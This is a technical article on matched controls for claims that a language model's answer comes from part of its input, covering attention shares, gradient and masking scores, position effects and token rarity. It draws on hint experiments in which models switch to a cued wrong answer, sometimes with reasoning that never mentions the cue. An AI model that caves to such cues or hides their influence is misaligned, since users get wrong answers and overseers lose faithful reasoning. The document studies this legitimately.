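# Matched controls for claims about which part of a text a language model's answer comes from

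## What an enrichment claim says and how it is calculated

Input attribution methods are used to explain a machine-learning model's output, such as a language model's answer to a multiple-choice question. They give each piece of the input a score for how much it contributed to that output. Researchers then add up the scores over a stretch of text, such as a source passage, a hint in the prompt, or the reasoning the model wrote before answering. When the total is large for the stretch's length, they tend to conclude that the answer came from that stretch.

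A finding of that kind is an enrichment claim. It is simple to calculate but harder to interpret, because commas, line breaks, rare words and stock phrases such as "the answer is" get high scores in many texts regardless of the answer, as do certain places in a prompt. A matched control is another passage with the same length, layout, kind of words and rough location, but without the content under test. Its score, like the effect of a placebo in a drug trial, cannot be due to what is being tested.

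### Tokens, positions and attention

A language model reads and writes tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. Each token has a numbered position in the text. A region is a set of positions that the researcher chooses in advance, such as those of the hint or the question.

As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, set out in their survey, the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer adds something to the vector at each position. One part of the layer, the feed-forward block, works on each position separately. The other part, attention, moves information between positions. An attention head compares a query vector $q_i$ at the reading position $i$ with a key vector $k_j$ at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns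 the comparisons into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The weights for one reading position add up to one, and the head uses them to compute a weighted average of information from the earlier positions. A model has many layers, each with many heads.

In this design, information only travels forward through the text, so the vector at a position cannot contain anything from the text after it. By the middle layers, that vector contains information from earlier tokens as well as its own.

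At the last position the model converts its final vector into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. An attribution method has to start from one such number, usually the logit or log-probability of the answer token, which the formulas below call $F$. The choice of $F$ can change the result. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, explained the same output tokens on 120 factual questions twice, once using their probability and once using its logarithm. Although the two quantities always rise and fall together, the resulting rankings of the prompt's tokens agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.47 (1 would mean the same order).

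### The hint experiment

The hint experiment provides a way to test whether enrichment claims are correct. The experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question twice, once on its own and once with added text that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the added text presumably contributed to the change.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this on 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 four-option questions. For each question, he drew a target at random from the three wrong options and used it in all six kinds of hint. One hint states that a Stanford professor believes the answer is the target. Three others state that the model chose the target in an earlier conversation, that an automated grader expects it, or that somebody got it from the answer key without authorization. A fifth puts the target's letter between tags that look like the data set's metadata. The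 sixth adds no text but reorders the options to put the target first, so there is no hint region to mark.

Young counts a hint as having influenced the model if the model gives the target answer with the hint but a different answer without it. Averaged over the kinds of hint, this happened in 20.2% of hinted runs for the least susceptible model and 44.6% for the most susceptible. The denominator includes runs in which the model had already picked the target without the hint, though these can never count as influenced. Young ran each question without a hint only once per model, so the design does not show how often a model would have switched to the target without one. Such switches should be rare because he had the model take its most likely token each time, but a second run without the hint could have checked this.

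The hint did not influence most of the hinted runs. It was still in the prompt, so an attribution method would have given its tokens scores in those runs too.

Designs differ in ways that affect a control. Young describes the hint as appended to the question in one passage and prepended to it in another, which matters for a claim about position. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, put the hint before the question and draw the hinted option from all the options except the model's first answer. When that first answer was wrong, the hint can point to the right one. The model may then switch to the hinted option because of the hint or because its second attempt at the question was better.

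A hint also contains very few tokens that could indicate an answer. In the metadata hint, only a single letter does this, and the rest is tag names and brackets. The letter is an identity-bearing token, meaning that it identifies the answer the hint points to. The brackets, like line breaks or the word "answer", are generic tokens, which can attract attribution in many texts whatever the answer. An enrichment figure for the whole hint mixes both kinds of token.

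### Four families of attribution score

The cheapest score is the attention weight itself, since the model computes it anyway. For a single head, the score of a region $R$ is the weight that the output positions $Y$ place on it:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(R) = \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{i \in Y} \sum_{j \in R} a_{ij}$$

The usual next step is to average over heads, which works badly because it counts every head equally, whether or not the head attends to relevant text. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) illustrates this with a question about a football player's shortest field goal. One head put high weight on the three distances in the passage that the answer mentioned, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the text. The paper instead learns one coefficient per head, fitted so that the weighted sum predicts the effect of removing tokens from the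 input. The weights of one reading position also add up to one, so a token can only gain weight that other tokens lose, a constraint that *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds into its method. Attention sinks, which are often the first tokens in the text, receive a great deal of weight while carrying little content, and this reduces every other region's share.

Gradient times input starts from the output. The gradient $\nabla_{x_j} F$ measures how $F$ responds to a very small change in the embedding $x_j$ at position $j$, and the score is its product with the embedding:

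$$s_j = \nabla_{x_j} F \cdot x_j$$

Gradient times input is a first-order estimate of how much $F$ would fall if a token were removed, because setting the token's embedding $x_j$ to zero changes $F$ by roughly $-\nabla_{x_j} F \cdot x_j$. The estimate is poor where $F$ is curved. For example, if $F(x) = \min(x, 1)$ and $x = 2$, the slope is zero, so gradient times input is zero, even though setting $x$ to zero would lower $F$ from 1 to 0.

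Integrated gradients repairs this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$ to the real one:

$$s_j = (x_j - x'_j) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_j} F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

In the toy case the slope is one over the first half of the path and zero over the second, so the average is one half and the score is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, the full change. In general the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness, but this can fail on real models. On a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, Nguyen measured a median gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change of 47% of that change, even with 200 steps along the path. When he removed tokens in ranked order, the token rankings still beat random ones on 91% of the outputs. The scores can therefore still be useful for ranking tokens,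 but it is risky to treat them as portions of a known total.

The baseline determines what the scores measure, and ordinary language models have no good candidate for one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this point by contrast with a model that learned during training to fill in masked tokens, and so treats a mask as "no information at this position". Models that write from left to right never learned to treat a zero vector or a padding token as missing information.

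Masking dispenses with gradients. The researcher removes or blanks the tokens of a region and runs the model again:

$$s_R = F(x) - F(x_{\setminus R})$$

Here $x_{\setminus R}$ is the input without the region. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define influence this way, with $F$ the log-probability of the text that the model originally produced, and they judge every method that needs less computation by how well it predicts the drop. The practical choices are still debatable. Deleting tokens shifts all later text to earlier positions. Liang and colleagues keep the positions by replacing each masked token with an end-of-text token, but the resulting input is unlike most of the model's training text. Masking one token at a time can also miss the effect of repeated information. If a hint names option C twice, removing either mention alone may change nothing. Liang and colleagues therefore mask all the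 tokens together and divide the resulting change among them by tracing it back through the network. The shares add up to the measured change.

### Signed scores and absolute mass

All of these scores except attention weights can be negative. A positive score means the token raised $F$, and a negative score means it lowered $F$. Suppose a hint reads "not B but C" and the model answers C. If the letter C contributes +4 and the letter B contributes −3, their signed total is 1 and their absolute total is 7. The signed total measures the region's net effect, while the absolute total measures the combined size of the contributions, regardless of direction.

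Enrichment claims nearly always use absolute attribution scores. The attribution mass of a region is the sum of its absolute scores, usually given as a share of the sum over the whole text. One reason for using absolute scores is that signed scores can add up to a total near or below zero, which makes shares of that total meaningless. Cancellation between positive and negative scores can also hide strong effects. For that reason, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) adds an absolute-value variant to its signed scores, though for links between a model's components rather than for words in a prompt. With absolute scores, however, noise no longer cancels, so forty tokens with scores scattered at random around zero have a substantial mass even though their signed total is near zero.

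Two papers that both report absolute mass can still mean different quantities, because an embedding has thousands of coordinates and there are different ways to combine their contributions into one score per token. If a token's contributions are +3 on one coordinate and −3 on another, adding them before taking the absolute value gives 0, while taking the length of the vector gives about 4.2. In *XU-RS*, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) use the vector length to rank tokens and a separate signed sum to check completeness. They warn that the ranking scores will not add up to the change in the output. Liang and colleagues count only the positive scores in some of their tests.

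### Raw and matched enrichment

Write $M(R)$ for the share of attribution mass in region $R$, $|R|$ for its number of tokens and $N$ for the number of tokens in the whole text. If $C$ is a matched control region of the same length, the two ratios are

$$E_{\text{raw}} = \frac{M(R)}{|R| / N}, \qquad E_{\text{matched}} = \frac{M(R)}{M(C)}$$

Raw enrichment compares the region with the average token of the text. Published work uses it under several names. *TAME* (2026), a study of which training tokens make a model misbehave after fine-tuning, reports that words in a tone of unwarranted certainty are "2.4× over-represented". These words hold 12.9% of the mass and 5.3% of the tokens, and dividing the first share by the second gives the raw enrichment. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) uses the word enrichment for the number of parameters of one type in a selected set, relative to the number in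 the model. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores within a sentence instead of summing them. With absolute scores, dividing that average by the average over the whole text gives raw enrichment.

An invented example shows how the two ratios can differ. A prompt has 400 tokens, of which 20 form a hint, and the hint receives 15% of the mass. The hint's token share is 5%, so its raw enrichment is 15 / 5 = 3.0, and a paper might well report that the model "focused on the hint". Another 20-token sentence in the prompt has the same form but points to no answer, and it receives 12% of the mass. That sentence has a raw enrichment of 2.4, so the hint's matched enrichment is 15 / 12 = 1.25. Splitting both regions by type of token shows which types account for the difference.

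| Share of attribution mass (invented figures) | Hint | Matched sentence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic tokens | 11% | 11% | 0 points |
| Remaining tokens | 4% | 1% | 3 points |
| Whole region | 15% | 12% | 3 points |

Most of the attribution that made the hint look special would also go to any sentence built like it. The other three points fall entirely outside the generic tokens, as expected if the hint's message matters. If the generic tokens had taken 14 points in the hint and the remaining tokens 1, both ratios would be the same, but the excess would be on the punctuation. The ratio for a whole region therefore can't show whether the message matters without this split. Even the split is not enough, because the remaining tokens of a hint include the option letter but perhaps also "Stanford", and a rare name may draw attribution because it is rare. The ratio for the remaining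 tokens, 4 / 1 = 4.0, is also fragile because its denominator is only one point, and a control at half a point would double it. The difference in points is safer and should be reported alongside the ratio, though it takes many prompts to tell whether three points exceed the ordinary variation between sentences.

Raw enrichment can also change with prompt length, which makes it hard to compare between long and short prompts. If 400 tokens of filler are added to the invented prompt and receive almost no mass, the hint still holds about 15% of the mass, but its token share drops to 2.5%. Raw enrichment doubles to 6.0, while matched enrichment stays at 1.25. Comparisons are also hard to interpret when they count different parts of the prompt. In Nguyen's experiment, the user's question held 25% of the absolute mass and the chat template's tokens held 36%. Excluding the template raises the question's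 share to 39%, although the model and the scores are unchanged.

Achara and colleagues ran a real comparison of this type, and their results show how much both ratios depend on the set-up. They explained a classifier's uncertainty about an answer, rather than the answer itself. The text had 205 tokens, including an eight-token clue, a fictional test result that distinguished between two plausible diagnoses. As controls they used every run of eight adjacent tokens that did not overlap the clue. With ordinary training questions as the baseline for integrated gradients, the clue received 2.07% of the mass, a raw enrichment of 0.53. The control runs averaged 3.40%, so the clue's ratio to the controls was 0.61. With the same question minus the clue as the baseline, the clue received 52.59% of the mass, which gave a raw enrichment of 13.5 and a ratio to the controls of about 31.

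Much of the clue's high enrichment in the second set of figures follows from how the comparison was constructed. Integrated gradients gives a score of exactly zero to any token whose embedding is the same in the baseline and the input, so most of the control runs could only score zero. If the 29-token case description is treated as the whole text, raw enrichment falls from 13.5 to 1.9, although no score changes. Achara and colleagues also had to shift and pad the baseline to align the two texts, which altered the difference they wanted to explain. The two versions of the question differed in uncertainty by 0.479 on a scale from 0 to 1 when processed normally, but by only 0.003 when the prepared baseline was used. More than half the mass fell on the clue even though this net change was close to zero. This is one synthetic example with controls matched only for length, and Achara and colleagues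 draw no conclusion from it about whether the model relied on the clue, but it is good evidence that a share of mass does not show how large an effect is.

### Mass, dependence and the place of computation

A sentence such as "the model got its answer from the hint" can mean at least three things. It can mean that the hint receives attribution mass, which is a fact about scores, or that the answer depends on the hint's content, so a different letter in the hint would have produced a different answer. It can also mean that the model computes the answer at the hint's positions, which is a claim about the vectors inside the network. Papers easily conflate these meanings, and evidence for the first takes much less work to get than evidence for the others.

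A region can receive high mass even when its content makes no difference to the answer. For example, a prompt might ask for the capital of France, offer Paris as option C, and end with the line "Examiner's note: the answer is C." The model answers C, and the colon, the word "answer" and the full stop receive high scores. If we change the note to say B and the model still answers C, it wasn't relying on the note, and those tokens received their mass for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues make the general point that a large internal value shows that something is present, but a later layer may cancel it.

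Mass can also land on content that affects the answer even though the computation happens elsewhere. If the prompt is "add 17 and 25" and the model writes 42, both numbers will score highly, and masking either would change the answer. But the model cannot have computed the sum at the position of "17", because information only travels forward and "25" comes later. The same holds for any hint placed before the question, as in Zaman and Srivastava's design. The vectors at the hint's positions are identical whatever question follows, so the model can only weigh the hint against the question at later positions.

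Activation patching can locate where in the model a computation happens. It replaces internal values in one run with values from another and measures the effect on the output. Zhang and colleagues describe the best-known case, in which Meng and colleagues (2022) used a sentence about the Space Needle that the model completes with "Seattle". Meng and colleagues added noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name, which made "Seattle" much less probable. They then restored the clean vectors one layer and one position at a time and recorded how much of the probability came back. Feed-forward blocks at the landmark's name in early layers and attention at the final token in later layers had the largest effects. The model retrieved the fact at the landmark's name and then moved it to the final token, which attribution shares over the input would not show.

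Conversely, an answer can depend on a region that holds little mass. Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can influence the answer through the model's written reasoning even when that reasoning never mentions the hint. Suppose a researcher explains only the final letter, C, and keeps the reasoning in place. Masking the hint hardly changes the probability of C because the reasoning already leads to C, so the hint's score is low. Without the hint, however, the model would have written different reasoning and perhaps chosen B. Liang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by scoring the entire stored response, including the reasoning, so the hint's score also reflects how much it raises the probability of the reasoning.

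## Attention shares and the effect of position

Of the kinds of evidence for an enrichment claim, attention weights take the least computation. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) scored every token of a prompt from its attention weights in 0.9 to 3.4 milliseconds on one processor thread, while its replacement experiment needed a full run of the model for each token. However, a region's share of attention can change a great deal while its content stays the same, because the share also depends on the rest of the prompt, the region's position and which heads the researcher examines.

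### Sinks and the fixed total

Attention sinks, the low-content tokens that draw much of a head's weight, are very common. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models. Words with little meaning and strong delimiters, the marks that separate parts of a text, can also be sinks, so the brackets around a tag in a hint may be sinks too.

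A common explanation for sinks is that softmax, the formula that computes a head's weights, makes them add up to one. For example, a head that mostly attends to earlier mentions of a name still has to distribute its full weight when the text contains no such mention, and much of that weight then goes to a sink.

A change in the sink can therefore alter a hint's share by itself. Suppose a head puts 80% of its weight on the first token, 4% on a hint and 16% on everything else. In a second prompt, the first token gets only 60%, but the head's comparisons with all other tokens are unchanged. Those tokens now share 40% instead of 20%, so the hint's share doubles to 8%.

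Comparing two regions avoids this problem within a single head. For one reading position $i$, the weights of two tokens $j$ and $k$ have the ratio

$$\frac{a_{ij}}{a_{ik}} = \exp\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j - q_i \cdot k_k}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

This formula does not include the sink, so the hint's matched enrichment is the same in both prompts as long as neither region contains the sink. After averaging over heads, the sink's effect no longer cancels exactly, because heads with weak sinks contribute more to both regions' totals.

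Researchers can also leave the sinks out and recalculate the shares, which gives the hint 20% in both prompts. They then need a rule for what counts as a sink. Su and colleagues describe a rule that counts a token as a sink if its total received attention exceeds the average by a large factor, such as 1,000. With that factor, no token in a 400-token prompt could qualify for a single head. Each of the 400 positions gives out a total weight of one, so the average token receives one and no token can receive more than 400.

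### Hints of different lengths

Text added to a prompt also takes attention away from the text that was already there. If a prompt has 50 tokens of instructions and a 150-token problem, and the last token attends to all of them equally, the problem receives 75% of the attention. Adding a 150-token hint lowers its share to 43%, and a 400-token hint lowers it to 25%. In this example, gibberish of the same length would lower the share by the same amount, so a researcher could not conclude from the drop that the model relied less on the problem as the hints became more useful.

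The hints in *H2R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) are open to this objection. Each of the 151 mathematical problems has three sub-questions that build on each other, and the model has to answer the third. The five conditions are no hint, the correct solution to the first sub-question, the correct solution to the second, a stronger model's solutions to both, and the correct solutions to both. None adds an uninformative text of the same length as a hint. More informative hints tend to be longer, so a fall in attention to the problem text from one condition to the next could come from length alone.

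A worked solution to an unrelated problem would be a good control for the hint, because it has the same format and could have the same length. If attention to the problem fell further with the hint than with this control, that would be evidence that the hint's content mattered. The two conditions with solutions to both sub-questions come closest to this comparison, since they differ mainly in whether the solutions are correct. But one set of solutions comes from a model and the other from human experts, so their lengths may differ.

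The accuracy results are better evidence that the hints helped. Across eight models, the solution to the first sub-question raised accuracy by an average of 5.5 points, and the solution to the second by 8.0. Irrelevant text seems unlikely to have this effect on hard mathematics, although ruling that out would require the same control.

### Why early tokens receive more attention

A region's position affects its attention even in a model that ignores content altogether. Suppose every token divides its attention equally among itself and all earlier tokens. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) uses this assumption to describe a model before training, when queries and keys are still unrelated. The token at position $i$ then gives a weight of $1/i$ to each position from 1 to $i$. Position $j$ therefore receives $1/i$ from itself and every later position. In a text of $n$ tokens, its total is

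$$w_j = \frac{1}{j} + \frac{1}{j+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n} = \sum_{i=j}^{n} \frac{1}{i}$$

In a 400-token prompt, position 20 receives 3.02 and position 380 receives 0.054, a ratio of about 56. Most of this difference arises because 381 positions can attend to the earlier token and only 21 can attend to the later one, a factor of 18. The remaining factor of three arises because many of the positions that attend to token 20 are early too, so they divide their attention among fewer tokens. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) derives the corresponding sum for a design in which tokens after the first cannot attend to themselves, which gives a ratio of about 59 for the same two positions.

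The effect of position is large enough to lead to an enrichment claim by itself. The model in this calculation cannot, by construction, distinguish a hint from any other text. Even so, a 20-token hint at the start of this prompt would receive 19.9% of all attention, a raw enrichment of 4.0. The same hint in the last 20 positions would receive 0.13%, a raw enrichment of 0.03.

These totals count the attention from every position in the text. If only attention from the last token is counted, uniform attention gives each position 1/400 and the advantage disappears. Uniform attention from answer tokens also gives every position in the prompt an equal share, so a study that uses only attention from the answer avoids this particular bias.

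However, trained models tend to give more attention to the first few tokens and to tokens close to the output (*Speculative Prefill*, 2025). *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) finds the bias toward nearby tokens in GPT-2's parameters, in the terms that depend only on position. A hint at the end of the prompt can therefore get a large share of the answer's attention just because it is close to the answer. Whether moving a hint to the end raises or lowers its share depends on which positions the researcher reads attention from.

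### Combining the layers

The last token's attention in a single layer misses information that arrived in several steps, for example from the hint to the question and from there to the answer. Attention rollout tries to include these indirect routes by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers. This brings the position effect back. If two layers both have uniform attention, the weight that reaches the last token from position $j$ is

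$$\sum_{i=j}^{n} \frac{1}{n} \cdot \frac{1}{i} = \frac{w_j}{n}$$

This sum is the same as the earlier one, so position 20 has 56 times the weight of position 380 even though the researcher reads only from the last token. With three layers the ratio is about 3,000. Real models also have residual connections, which carry each token's vector forward unchanged alongside the attention output. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* includes these connections in its formula. If they supply half of each layer's output, the two-layer ratio falls to about 2.4, but adding layers increases it again.

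Jin and colleagues looked for the same effect in trained models. They represent a model as a network with one node for each token after each layer, and the attention weights and residual connections determine the strengths of the links. Attention flow, an older score, is the largest amount that could pass from a token to the answer position if the links were pipes with capacities equal to their strengths. In three Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tokens exactly by position, from earliest to latest, in 383 of 384 prompts. The tendency was weaker in a Llama model, where the correlation between the score and a token's closeness to the answer was between −0.67 and −0.55.

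The cause is the number of routes. For a token $m$ positions before the answer in a model with $L$ layers, this number is

$$\binom{m + L - 1}{L - 1}$$

In a 28-layer model, there are 28 routes to the answer position from the token just before it, and about $3 \times 10^{27}$ from a token 100 positions back. Jin and colleagues prove that if all links were equally strong, attention flow would grow in proportion to $m + 1$ and rollout would grow much faster.

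Such a ranking could have been right if early tokens had more influence. To check, they replaced each of 12 tokens per prompt with another of the same kind, such as a letter with a letter, and measured the change in the model's preference for its answer. The effects were nearly independent of position. A score that uses only the strongest route from each token to the answer did much better, with rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.68 with the measured effects. That is close to the limit, since the effects of two different random replacements of the same token agreed only at 0.59 to 0.71.

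This score may not work for hints. In all of these tasks, the model looks up a letter or word in the prompt, and information about it can reach the answer in one copying step. When the answer depends on both a hint and the model's own knowledge of the question, the information may travel by several routes, none of them dominant.

### Measuring the position effect and removing it

A researcher can also measure the usual attention at each position, rather than rely on a formula, and correct for it. Ren, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *When Entropy Is Not Enough*, did this as part of a method for predicting the length of a model's answer. Their raw score is the average attention a token receives from all positions of the prompt in the last layer. Using training prompts, they estimated the usual score for each head, prompt length and relative position, and in effect divided each token's score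 by it. This reduced the scores' average correlation with a baseline that depends only on position from 0.54 to 0.09. The paper gives no formula for the baseline, but it must fall steadily from the first token to the last, as the sum of $1/i$ does, because rank correlations with it are the exact opposites of those with plain position.

This kind of correction can also remove too much. If the hint is in the same place in every sampled prompt, the usual score for that place already includes the attention that the hint's content attracts. Dividing by that score would then cancel the effect being tested, so the researcher should estimate the usual scores from prompts without hints.

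Attention is still not a measure of importance after the position effect is removed. In a study by Ren and colleagues, three annotators rated the tokens of 240 prompts. They considered 68% of the top 30% of tokens by corrected score important. The paper's figures imply that they considered about 44% of all tokens important, so choosing tokens by corrected score did about one and a half times as well as choosing at random. The comparison leaves out the raw scores, so it does not show whether the correction helped.

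Another option is to move the content. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) examines the text half of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The first sentence of a long caption is often a summary and gets the most attention, which could be due to its position or its content. Swapping it with the fourth sentence showed that both matter, since early positions still scored higher and the summary still received extra attention in its new place. The study measured attention scores before softmax, so competition for a fixed total cannot explain the result. The same swap would work for a hint and its control sentence.

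### Region lift and the choice of heads

Some researchers report attention for individual heads instead of averaging over them. *Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) does so for Qwen3-14B as it assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. The prompt lists all 5,651 candidate codes, and the first letter of each code stands for a broad clinical area, called a chapter. When the model writes this letter, some heads attend strongly to the lines of the list that belong to the chosen chapter, with a "region lift" (the raw enrichment for a single head) of up to 9.4.

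Saha Roy gives no random-head figure for comparison with the 9.4, but does give one for other attention shares. One head puts 33% of its attention on earlier mentions of a similar code at the character where the two codes differ, while random heads put 2% there. Another group of heads puts 25% of its attention on the discharge summary shortly before the model writes some of the chapter letters, compared with 8% for random heads. Random heads process the same text in the same order, so they control well for length, position and formatting to the extent that these affect all heads alike. They cannot rule out that the first head responds to anything that looks like a code. Its attention to a different code is a better test of that. The head puts 13% on earlier mentions of the code it is helping to write, which suggests some preference for the similar code, although the number of mentions also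 affects these shares.

Interventions provide stronger evidence. Blocking this head's attention to the earlier mentions removed the head's whole effect on the choice, while blocking its attention to matched positions elsewhere removed none of it. When Saha Roy edited the earlier mention in the text, the model's preference for its chosen character fell, but the test detected no difference between replacing the mention with filler and replacing it with another code. The choice therefore depends on that place in the text, but it has not been shown to depend on which code is there.

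Another difficulty with comparing chosen heads and random ones is that the chosen heads were picked for standing out, and any ranking of the model's 1,600 heads will put some at the top. Saha Roy ran the ranking procedure at positions in ordinary prose where the model was not choosing a code, with a random letter as the target. Even after a correction for multiple tests, it classified 309 heads as having a positive effect and 282 as having a negative one. Subtracting each head's effect at these positions from its effect at real decisions solves much of this problem. With this subtraction, the procedure found no heads in a check that compared one half of the prose positions with the other.

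Attention shares are just as vulnerable to selection. Suppose a region holds 5% of the tokens, and the heads' measured attention to it averages 5% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, all of it noise. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of 1,600 heads will be about 3.4 standard deviations above the average, at about 12%. A paper that covered only this head would report a raw enrichment of 2.3. Measuring the same head on new prompts would bring the enrichment back to around 1. But if the head has a lasting preference for brackets, new prompts won't help, and only a matched control region can reveal the problem.

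### Attention to the letter in the cue

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) report the most detailed test of attention as evidence in hint experiments in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. They define a cue as a hint towards a wrong option, such as a user's remark "I think the answer is B". In their terms, a model caves if it answers correctly without the cue but picks the cued option with it. At the last token of the prompt, some attention heads, which they call readers, attend most strongly to the letter of the cued option.

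In five models, attention to this letter separates the questions on which the model caves from those on which it resists, with an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.995. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen caving case has a higher score than a randomly chosen resisting case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. It was measured on questions not used to choose the attention heads or, in one case, with heads fixed beforehand.

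In Llama-3.1-8B, two chosen heads reach an AUROC of 0.869. A probe, a simple classifier that predicts caving from internal values, reaches 0.868 using the outputs of random heads. The tie shows that information about the coming answer is available in many places by the last token, so a high AUROC for the chosen heads is weak evidence that they have a special role. The chosen heads even had an advantage, since Gupta and colleagues had found them using some of the same questions. The tie does not show that random heads attend to the letter just as much, because the probe does not use attention weights.

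They also point out that attention to the letter is partly a result of the answer the model is already forming. The letter appears in the option labels and, for 92 to 95% of the questions, in the list of letters that the instructions ask the model to choose from. A head may attend to it because the model is about to choose that option for other reasons. Prompts without any cue give an estimate of how often this happens. For the Tulu and OLMo models, the figures below give the percentage of questions on which the readers' strongest attention is on the letter.

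| Prompt | Model chooses that letter | Model answers correctly or resists |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 22–47% | 4% |
| With cue | 66–91% | 14–18% |

Much of the separation is present without a cue. The rest is consistent with heads taking the letter from the cue, but the cue also adds another copy of the letter for them to attend to.

A second analysis compares checkpoints, the saved versions of a model from different stages of training. For each of 15 checkpoints from five models, Gupta and colleagues took the head that attended most to the cue within a fixed band of layers. Its rate of attention to the cued letter correlated with caving at 0.96. Most of this correlation comes from the difference between base models, which have had no training as assistants, and later checkpoints. Among the ten later checkpoints alone, the correlation is 0.58, which could be chance (p = 0.08). The choice of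 questions also widens this difference, because they were selected so that the final checkpoint of each family caves on nearly all of them.

When they chose the head once, on the base model, and followed it through later training, the correlation was −0.47. With only ten checkpoints, this is compatible with no relationship at all, so it doesn't show that attention to the letter protects against caving. But it does undermine the interpretation of the 0.96 as a particular head attending more to the letter as the model becomes more likely to cave. The 0.96 is evidence for the weaker claim that checkpoints that cave more tend to have some head in the band that attends to the letter, possibly a different one each time. The two correlations aren't perfectly comparable, since they use different numbers of checkpoints and the best head in a base model may have no role later.

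The interventions in the same paper show that attention to the letter poorly identifies the heads that affect the answer. Replacing the outputs of eight heads with their values from a run without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the caved answers in three models, while replacing random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. Only one of the nine readers listed for these models is among the eight most effective heads of its model, and most of the readers had almost no effect when replaced on their own. The heads with large effects usually attended most strongly to other tokens.

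Attention can change without any change in behaviour. The final stage of training made Tulu-3-8B more susceptible to cues and raised its readers' attention to the cued letter. Gupta and colleagues scaled the readers' attention to the cue in each checkpoint to match the other's, but neither checkpoint's susceptibility moved towards the other's. Scaling attention in the six layers below the readers moved susceptibility almost all the way to the other checkpoint's level. In OLMo-2-7B, the readers' total attention to the cue text fell slightly during the final stage, although the cue's effect on the answer grew.

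Attention is more useful once other evidence has established what a head does. In Gemma-2-2b, replacing head outputs had already shown that one head was important for caving. On open questions where the user suggested a wrong answer, masking the six tokens that received the most attention from this head restored the correct answer in 88% of cases, compared with 87% for masking the exact words of the wrong answer.

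## Gradient attribution by type of token, and controls for rare words

Unlike attention weights, gradient scores measure how the output responds to each token, but they can also depend on the kind of token, regardless of the text's meaning. Rare words may score higher than common ones, and the score of a long word split into several tokens depends on how the researcher combines the tokens' scores.

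### Rare words and the size of embeddings

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the token's embedding, so an embedding twice as long would double the score if the gradient stayed the same. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which rare tokens had longer embeddings than frequent ones, which would give rare words an advantage.

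This isn't true of every model. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) plots embedding length against token frequency for two versions of OLMo-1B, early in training. In the version with a separate table of input embeddings, nearly all lengths were around 0.8 to 1.0 regardless of frequency. In the version that uses the same table to read and predict tokens, length rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then fell.

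A longer embedding also doesn't necessarily give a higher score, because the gradient changes with it. Most language models rescale each vector to a standard size before a layer processes it. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* found that the entries of rare tokens' embeddings varied more (spread had a rank correlation of −0.63 with token count), but that dividing by this spread removed the differences in length. If a model used only the rescaled embedding, doubling the original would change nothing, and gradient times input would be zero for every token. Real models also pass the original embedding on through their residual connections, so the scores are not zero, but it is hard to predict how they depend on length.

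Rarity can also affect the scores in other ways. The same paper isolated the part of each head's attention that depends only on the attended token, and in one head this part correlated with token frequency at −0.68. If rare tokens get more attention, they have more opportunity to affect the output. With integrated gradients, the score also depends on the difference between the token's embedding and the baseline's. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) found that replacing a rare word moves the embedding further than replacing a common one. A baseline made of replacement words would therefore tend to give rare words higher scores.

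Direct measurements mostly come from older models. Java, Shahid and Agarwal (2024), in *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*, trained a small recurrent network to classify sentiment and found that the total gradient on a word's embedding fell as the word became more frequent. Their theoretical explanation fails because it requires the information in a word, $-\log p$, to approach zero while $p$ stays below one. The measurement does not depend on that explanation, but results from a small recurrent network may not hold for current language models.

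*Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives* (2020) applied integrated gradients to models that predict how guilty readers consider a suspect. The scores varied most for rare words. This variation adds to attribution mass because positive and negative scores do not cancel when their absolute values are summed. Some of it may occur only because a rare word's score is estimated from fewer occurrences.

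### Words that span several tokens

Tokenizers often split rare words into pieces. *Inseq* (2023), a software toolkit for attribution, gives the example of "Explanation", which could become "Expl" and "anation". A researcher who wants one score per word has to combine the pieces' scores, and there is no single convention for this. *More Than Words* (2021) averages the scores. Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, add them, because this preserves the completeness of integrated gradients.

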